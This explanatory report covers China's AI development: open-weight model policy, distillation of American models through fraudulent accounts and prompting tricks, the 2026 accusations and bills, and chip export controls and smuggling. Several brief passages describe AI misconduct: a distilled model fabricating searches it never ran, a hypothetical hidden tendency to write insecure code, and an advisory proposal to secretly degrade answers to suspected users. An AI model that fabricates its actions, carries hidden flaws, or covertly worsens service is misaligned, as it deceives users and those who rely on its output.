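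The draft would still move the decision to publish a model from its developer to a ministry. Developers would have to apply for permission, and the ministry could later stop automatically approving applications. In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that China would begin to restrict access gradually in late 2028. One method they describe is selling a model's answers for six months before publishing its weights. A model that was five months behind the American frontier when it went on sale would be about 11 months behind by the time foreigners could download its weights.

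### American proposals to block Chinese models

American officials have considered ways to discourage or block the use of Chinese models, according to an Axios report quoted by Interconnects. In 2025, the Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

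By mid-October 2026, the United States had neither put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List nor banned their models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, American companies' own defences against distillation, and support for American open models. Some states had acted earlier, including Texas, which barred DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025.

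No general ban seems to have followed by early December. The rules Washington issued on 16 November restrict remote access to American chips, according to Tang's (2026) *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

An American ban would not make Chinese weights excludable. The United States could stop its own companies from using K3, but not companies in Brazil or hackers in Russia. Interconnects argues that a ban would make Americans less safe, because attackers abroad could still use Chinese open models to look for weaknesses in American networks, while the best models available to American defenders would have safeguards that limit their use in cybersecurity.

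The best argument for restrictions is that a Chinese model could have hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations. Having the weights makes such flaws easier to look for, but nobody yet knows how to rule them out in a model of K3's size. This is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of weapons systems and power stations, but a weaker reason to stop a university from studying one. Any broader ban would be easiest to enforce against the large cloud companies, most of which already need Moonshot's permission to sell access to K3.

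## How much can be copied from a model's answers?

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop customers from distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. When Chinese companies do this to American models, American officials call it theft, and they blame it for much of China's progress.

Distillation gives a latecomer excellent training data for very little money, but not the original model. It works much better for some skills than for others.

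### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A developer who wants to distil a teacher goes through four steps:

1. Choose questions that exercise a skill the student lacks, such as fixing faults in computer code.
2. Send the questions to the teacher, usually through its API, and save the answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers. A program can run code or check a calculation, while an essay needs a person or another model to judge it.
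4. Train the student on the remaining pairs of questions and answers.

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says distillation is now mostly a way of producing training data. The teacher can also invent practice tasks or mark the student's attempts, and the student's developer can use those marks as rewards in reinforcement learning.

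### What customers don't see

The original method needed more than answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to squeeze the abilities of a large network into a small one, and they had full access to the large one. Their networks sorted images and sounds into classes. Such a network calculates a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

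q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a network looks at a photo of a BMW and gives these scores:

| Possible answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.4% |

The right answer alone tells the student that the photo shows a BMW. The full list also tells it that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot. The higher temperature makes this information large enough to affect training. If p_i are the teacher's probabilities and q_i the student's, training minimises

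C = −Σ_i p_i log q_i,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from its training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

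A language model produces a similar list of probabilities for every token it writes, but a customer normally sees only the token it picked. Suppose that after "take the tablets with", the teacher gives "food" 60%, "water" 35% and "milk" 5%, and writes "food". The customer has to treat "food" as 100% likely and everything else as impossible, so the formula shrinks to

C = −log q("food").

Training a student model on another model's answers is ordinary next-word training, the same thing developers do with text from the internet. If the model gives "food" a 60% chance of coming next and a customer could ask for that word a hundred times, "food" would come up about 60 times, and the student would learn the right proportions. But long answers rarely share more than their first few words, so at most points the student sees only one sample of the next word. It therefore needs many more examples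 than a student that sees the probabilities. Some APIs show the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which helps a copier a little.

### The Shanghai experiment

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) showed how far a university team could get with text alone. The team, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gave hard mathematics problems to OpenAI's o1 models, which show only a summary of their reasoning. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, the team got round this by prompting o1-mini to expand its summaries.

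A student model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B then solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition. The early version of o1, o1-preview, had solved 12, and the student's teacher, o1-mini, had solved 21. The student's one-problem lead over o1-preview means little, and the comparison leaves out the student's score before training.

In a separate run, Huang and colleagues tested whether the training helped outside mathematics. They picked about 5,000 answers in which o1 had reviewed its own work, and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. They then trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages.

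| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General questions from the Auto-J set, marked by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General questions from the LIMA set, marked by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false claims in a question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| WildSafety, a set of safety questions | 92.0 | 86.5 |

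The student model had learned a way of working, such as planning and checking, rather than facts, and it used this method on questions unrelated to mathematics. Its answers sometimes included made-up results from searches it had not run. Experts marked answers to only 50 questions per set, and they may have preferred longer and better organised answers. Still, 5,000 answers are very few for gains of 6 to 10 points.

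### What copies well and what doesn't

Experiments in 2025 confirmed that a model's reasoning is easy to copy when the model's outputs include it. In its January paper on R1, DeepSeek tried two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. With reinforcement learning, the model reached 47% on the AIME. With distillation, which meant training on about 800,000 examples mostly written by R1, it reached 72.6%, close to R1's own 79.8%. Distillation took much less compute, but it depended on R1, which DeepSeek had produced by reinforcement learning on a far larger model.

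The following month, researchers at Berkeley found that a student model mostly learns the structure of the reasoning. Training a similar model on 17,000 worked solutions raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Using solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%, but shuffling the steps lowered it sharply.

This is why American developers hide their models' reasoning, and why copiers try to reconstruct it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction can be useful, but it may leave out the dead ends and corrections that the Shanghai team looked for when choosing its examples.

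A copier also can't collect answers that the teacher refuses to give. If an American model declines to write an attack on a web browser, the copier gets only an example of a refusal. This may help explain why Kimi K3 did so well at building websites and so badly in hacking tests, though Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

The student doesn't reliably inherit the teacher's caution either. The Shanghai model's score on WildSafety fell because its mathematics examples didn't teach it to be careful. A distilled model may therefore lack some dangerous skills that didn't appear in the teacher's answers, and also lack safeguards on the dangerous skills it has.

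Long tasks are harder to copy than short ones because small errors add up. A teacher that gets 99% of steps right completes a 32-step task in 72% of attempts, while a student that gets 97% of steps right completes it in 38%. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further on a long network attack than on short hacking tasks, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that distillation was the cause.

A model's answers also reveal very little about how to design a network or run it cheaply. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes this point in defence of Chinese developers, citing the designs DeepSeek invented to process long texts at lower cost. Fudan is an interested party, but the argument is sound because nobody can work out such a design from Claude's answers.

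A student model that only imitates its teacher generally can't surpass it. Huang and colleagues warn that a student never can, but its developer can go on to train it by trial and error, using a program instead of the teacher to check its answers. Distillation can therefore bring a developer close to the frontier quickly, but the developer then has to do its own research.

### The accusations of 2026

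On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, understanding images |
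| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic is a competitor that campaigns for stricter chip controls. But OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its restrictions and collect its models' answers, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation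 Campaigns*.

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. Those exchanges still numbered 30 times the answers that the Shanghai team used in its second run.

The American government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies, mainly Chinese, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of accounts. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and look for ways to punish those responsible. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he also wrote that the resulting models only appear to perform comparably, and only on selected benchmarks. This is a weaker claim than saying that China can copy whole models.

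In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the administration accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation, which makes small, efficient models, from large-scale covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

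The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, but offered no direct evidence that the government had ordered it.

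Part of the case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a campaign that helped train V3 and R1 and targeted models including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three American models came out, so their answers can only have gone into later versions. Of the models listed, only some variants of GPT-4 are old enough to have helped train the original V3 and R1.

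The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. The answers themselves would have cost very little. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a strong model, a billion tokens cost $15,000. The much larger omissions are DeepSeek's own earlier research, which it openly excluded, and whatever American companies had spent building the teacher models.

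In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found that distillation had spread from universities to industry, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

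This evidence is better than the accusations in one respect, because the researchers described their own methods. But the examples mostly concern small, cheap models. One paper from February 2026 used GPT-4o as the teacher model, which was by then almost two years old and too far behind for anyone to reach the frontier by copying it.

#### China's reply

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been less combative in talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against any real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

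Fudan University accuses the United States of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the early open models Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models, and few people called that theft. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Fudan's example of Cursor is weaker. The American company built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not mention it. But Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers and does not sell to China. The comparison with the pirated books is harder to dismiss, since in both cases a company took material from people who had not agreed to its use.

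### Is distillation the main reason China keeps up?

An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the primary cause.

The Nelson-Phelps model can express the disagreement in months of lag. If the absorption rate Φ and the frontier growth rate g are both 1 a year, the follower lags by 8.3 months. If distillation accounts for half of Φ, stopping it completely would lengthen the lag to 13.2 months. If it accounts for a fifth, the lag would grow to only 9.7 months. These numbers are illustrative, but even the official's view does not imply that China would fall years behind without distillation.

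Some evidence suggests that the contribution is large. In DeepSeek's own experiment with the Qwen model, good examples beat reinforcement learning by 25 points. Kimi K3 is also strongest in the kind of work that Moonshot had collected from Claude, such as coding. But customers pay for coding, so Moonshot would have concentrated on it in any case.

However, Chinese developers can do a great deal without a teacher model to copy, as DeepSeek's experimental version of R1 showed. Chinese laboratories must also do more than copy, because they have published new designs and algorithms that American laboratories have adopted.

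Distillation also can't explain a lag of only a few weeks, because a lab can't start copying a model until that model is on sale, and then needs time to collect answers, train and test. It could well explain part of the difference between a five-month lag and a nine-month one. Toner's view seems the best supported, at least for general ability. For particular skills such as operating software tools, where good examples are scarce and expensive to make, distillation may well be the main cause.

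### Why developers can't shut copiers out

The qualities that make an answer useful to a customer also make it useful for training another model. A programmer wants correct code with a clear explanation, and so does someone copying the model. Developers therefore can't tell from a single request what the answer will be used for. They have to look for patterns across many requests, such as thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill.

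Copiers hide these patterns by spreading their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a month. Resellers in China run services called "transfer stations", which offer access to American models through pools of accounts at a fraction of the official price. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

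The resale business operates openly. ASIS International reports that a congressional committee found listings on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, with as many as 50,000 transactions. The committee also found that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had made about 11,000 modified copies of two public programs for rerouting requests.

Some answers reach copiers without fraud, because customers post them online. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them on purpose. A developer could close this route only by stopping its customers from publishing the answers they buy.

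#### What defences cost honest users

Copiers are rare among a large developer's customers, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest ones. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 21,600 copiers and 99,760 honest customers. About four out of five flagged accounts would be honest. To get that share below half, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrongly flagged honest accounts from 1% to about 0.2%.

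Stricter identity checks would help prevent copying, but they slow down real customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because copiers often pose as them. Hiding the model's reasoning makes distillation less effective, but customers then find it harder to see where an answer went wrong.

The September advisory recommends a more troubling defence, in which developers give suspected copiers slightly worse answers, for instance with shallower reasoning, without telling them. A copier who noticed would switch accounts, but the secrecy also means that an honest customer suspected by mistake would pay for worse answers and have no way to find out. SecureWorld points out that now the advice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether this is happening to them.

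In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a related method that changes the model's choice of words so that its reasoning makes poor training material. Every customer gets the altered text, so the developer doesn't have to identify the copiers, but the model becomes somewhat less accurate. Developers face this trade-off with every defence except not selling the model.

### American law and pending bills

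Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so a customer who trains a competing model on their models' answers may be breaking a contract. But a contract claim is of little use against a company in China that signed up through a reseller under a false name.

Other American laws might apply, but prosecutors have not yet tested them on distillation. A court could treat the copied answers as trade secrets, although the developer sells them to anyone who pays. Just Security describes computer fraud law as a better fit because it covers people who use false credentials to get past access controls, but the United States would struggle to put anyone in China on trial. Copyright is not much help because American law requires a human author, and a model wrote the answers.

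Congress has been working on a more specific law. The main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would not ban distillation. As introduced in April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed American model's capabilities without permission in order to train another model. The copier must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the requests.

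The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the Commerce Department would consider adding them to the Entity List. The president could freeze the attackers' American assets. Since breaking the terms of service is enough to qualify as an attacker, American companies would in effect decide which foreign customers risk sanctions. The definition extends beyond China, so it would also cover a French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms.

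The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

A milder bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one sponsor, Pat Harrigan, believes China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind and copying for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary research.

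The administration can add a company to the Entity List without a new law if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security recommends starting by listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and moving to financial sanctions if they carry on. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

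The Commerce Department already put one of the six companies, Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu, for helping to modernise the Chinese military. If the September advisory is right, Z.AI later took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released more than a year after the listing.

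## Can a shortage of chips stop a copier?

A shortage of chips can slow a copier, but it has not stopped Chinese developers from training models within months of the frontier. The shortage affects how many copies of a given model China can run more than whether China can obtain the model.

Compute is the one part of AI capability that nobody can copy, since each additional chip takes as much silicon and memory as the first. Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC in turn needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the fast memory that goes into AI chips. Washington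 can therefore keep chips from Chinese buyers by pressuring a handful of companies in friendly countries, but it can't restrict ideas this way.

### What training takes

Researchers estimate the number of calculations needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

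DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24. By DeepSeek's account, this took a little under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips.

Epoch's estimates for American models are mostly much higher, though American developers disclose so little that Epoch labels some of the figures speculative.

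| Model | Released | Training compute, in 10^24 operations | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

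Training Grok 4 on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have taken more than 22 years. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, came within 2.4 points of it with less than a hundredth of the computing. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, a developer can make up for a lot of missing chips. Moonshot had four more months of other people's research to draw on, and distillation may have spared it some expensive trial and error.

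The two OpenAI models are a better test of how much chips matter, because the same company released both in the same week and presumably had the same know-how for each. GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computing as gpt-oss-120b and scored 10 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to be small and cheap, so computing doesn't account for all 10 points.

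The formula also covers only the final run. Laboratories use many more chips for small experiments and failed runs, and a developer short of chips has to skip some of this work.

### What running a copy takes

At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a powerful chip that the United States has allowed some Chinese companies to buy, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and

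1,400 / 141 ≈ 9.9,

so the weights alone need ten chips. The files that Moonshot published are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and need twelve. Some memory must also be free for the intermediate results of each conversation. Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so one working copy takes two servers, or 16 chips.

Sixteen chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, cost about half a million dollars. A university or a mid-sized company can afford that, and no export control will keep 16 chips out of a country the size of China. A shortage of chips therefore can't stop a copier that wants one copy of a published or stolen model.

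Running many copies of a model can take far more computing than training it. Producing or reading a token takes about 2 × N operations, a third of what it takes to train on one. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, running it takes more computing than the final training run after about 44 trillion tokens. A research institute of China Telecom forecasts that China will use about 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 (reported in Li 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Processing all of them with a model of that size would take as much computing as 2,250 training runs. The real figure is lower because many users choose smaller models and servers can reuse their work on repeated text, but it is still far more than training takes.

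The number of copies may matter more than having the model at all. Each copy can serve many users or work on many problems at once. With 10,000 H200s, a company can run 625 copies of Kimi K3, and with 600,000 it can run 37,500. The difference matters little to a person who wants one answer, but a great deal to a government that wants to check all of its software for flaws or a laboratory that uses its models to do AI research. For the laboratory, more copies may also lead to a better next model.

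### Falling costs help the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the leader can stay ahead even though training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, which seems to favour latecomers.

Their model has two steps. Money buys calculations, at a rate that depends on the price of chips, and calculations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the quality of the algorithms. If i is the investment, f_h the effect of hardware and f_a that of algorithms, then

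performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, for the leader as much as for anyone else.

Suppose better algorithms still cut the computing needed to train a given model 2.8-fold a year, as they did between 2012 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Together, these would cut the cost of training that model to about a quarter each year. If the leader spends $400 million on a model, a latecomer with $100 million can train an equally good one a year later. But by then the leader can spend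 another $400 million on a model that would have cost $1.6 billion the year before.

In general, if the leader has R times the latecomer's budget and efficiency improves k-fold a year, the lag in years is

lag = ln(R) / ln(k).

With R = 4 and k = 4, the lag is one year. With R = 10, it is 20 months. Cheaper training shortens the lag but does not change R. An old capability becomes more like a public good as its price falls, but only those who can pay for the newest capability have it.

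Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumptions of this simplest version. Large companies have raised their spending faster than small ones, which increases R. They also keep some algorithms secret, so the latecomer's costs fall more slowly than theirs. Published weights help the latecomer, which can use them without training anything.

A latecomer can catch up completely where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader would add almost no value. But in direct contests, such as trading shares or arguing a lawsuit, even a slightly better model may earn its user most of the rewards.

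#### How fast costs are falling now

Epoch's table allows a rough check on whether algorithms have kept improving at that pace since 2023. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 came out two years after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of the computing. That works out to a saving of at least 2.5-fold each year, because V3 was also a much better model.

The cost of using a model has fallen faster still. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so the cost of the computing has probably fallen more slowly. A latecomer a year behind may need only a few per cent of the chips the leader needed to offer the same answers.

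### American export controls

The United States began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Over the next three years, Nvidia repeatedly designed chips that fell just within the rules, and the government repeatedly changed the rules to cover them.

| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stops sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of machines for making advanced chips | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips |
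| October 2023 | Drops the test of connection speed, so the rules now cover the H800 | Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory | Huawei draws on memory it has stockpiled |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Washington allows sales again that summer |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 | Beijing limits imports |
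| November 2026 | Restricts renting out chips abroad to Chinese companies | Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence |

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which could calculate as fast as the banned H100 but which the first version of the export controls let China buy for a year. V3 is better evidence of a weakness in that first version than of a failure of export controls in general, though it is often cited as proof that they fail.

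The H200 decision was the largest relaxation. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case, and it approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

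Beijing then became the obstacle. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

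That last figure may be too high. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

#### The rule of 16 November 2026

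Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia H100 chip could legally rent one. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing over the internet was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American controls therefore didn't bar a data centre in Malaysia from renting its chips to a laboratory in Beijing.

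The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, but exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Data centres that already have large Chinese customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to American chips.

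Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. With that many chips, DeepSeek would have needed nearly five months to train V3.

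A Chinese developer could stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres, unless the data centres work as a single system, in which case the rule counts their chips together. A large training run needs a single system, but running separate copies of a finished model does not, so the rule will probably hinder training models more than running them.

It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, because officials believe chips in these countries are especially likely to end up elsewhere.

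A less noticed part of the November rule formally abolishes an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The outgoing Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, in a broader regulation that the Trump administration never enforced. The American government now relies on chips to limit what China can do, and has left the protection of weights mainly to the companies that own them.

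Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Both spoke warmly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips are excludable only if somebody checks where they go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the AI computing power in China.

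The range is wide because no one can observe much directly. Customs records offer one clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree, but rarely by that much, and smuggling is an obvious explanation for the missing exports.

American officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a company that reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of Nvidia chips. Some of these may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes the November rule as partly a response to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

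Renting was legal and may have added even more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's foreign computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out three weeks before the new rule and now looks much too high, unless Washington grants licences freely.

If these estimates are about right, China had the equivalent of 2 million H100s inside the country at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled, and Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of another 1 million abroad. Stricter enforcement could therefore cut off much of China's supply of new computing power, but it wouldn't remove the chips already in China.

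### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its chips are slower than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them.

Huawei can try to close the gap by building faster chips, connecting more of them into one system and improving the software that keeps them in use. American controls most directly limit the first, because Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and Huawei can't freely buy foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. This could happen even if Huawei made no fewer chips, because Nvidia is growing very fast.

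Satellite pictures show the same gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, so chips are the bottleneck.

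### Each country's share of computing power

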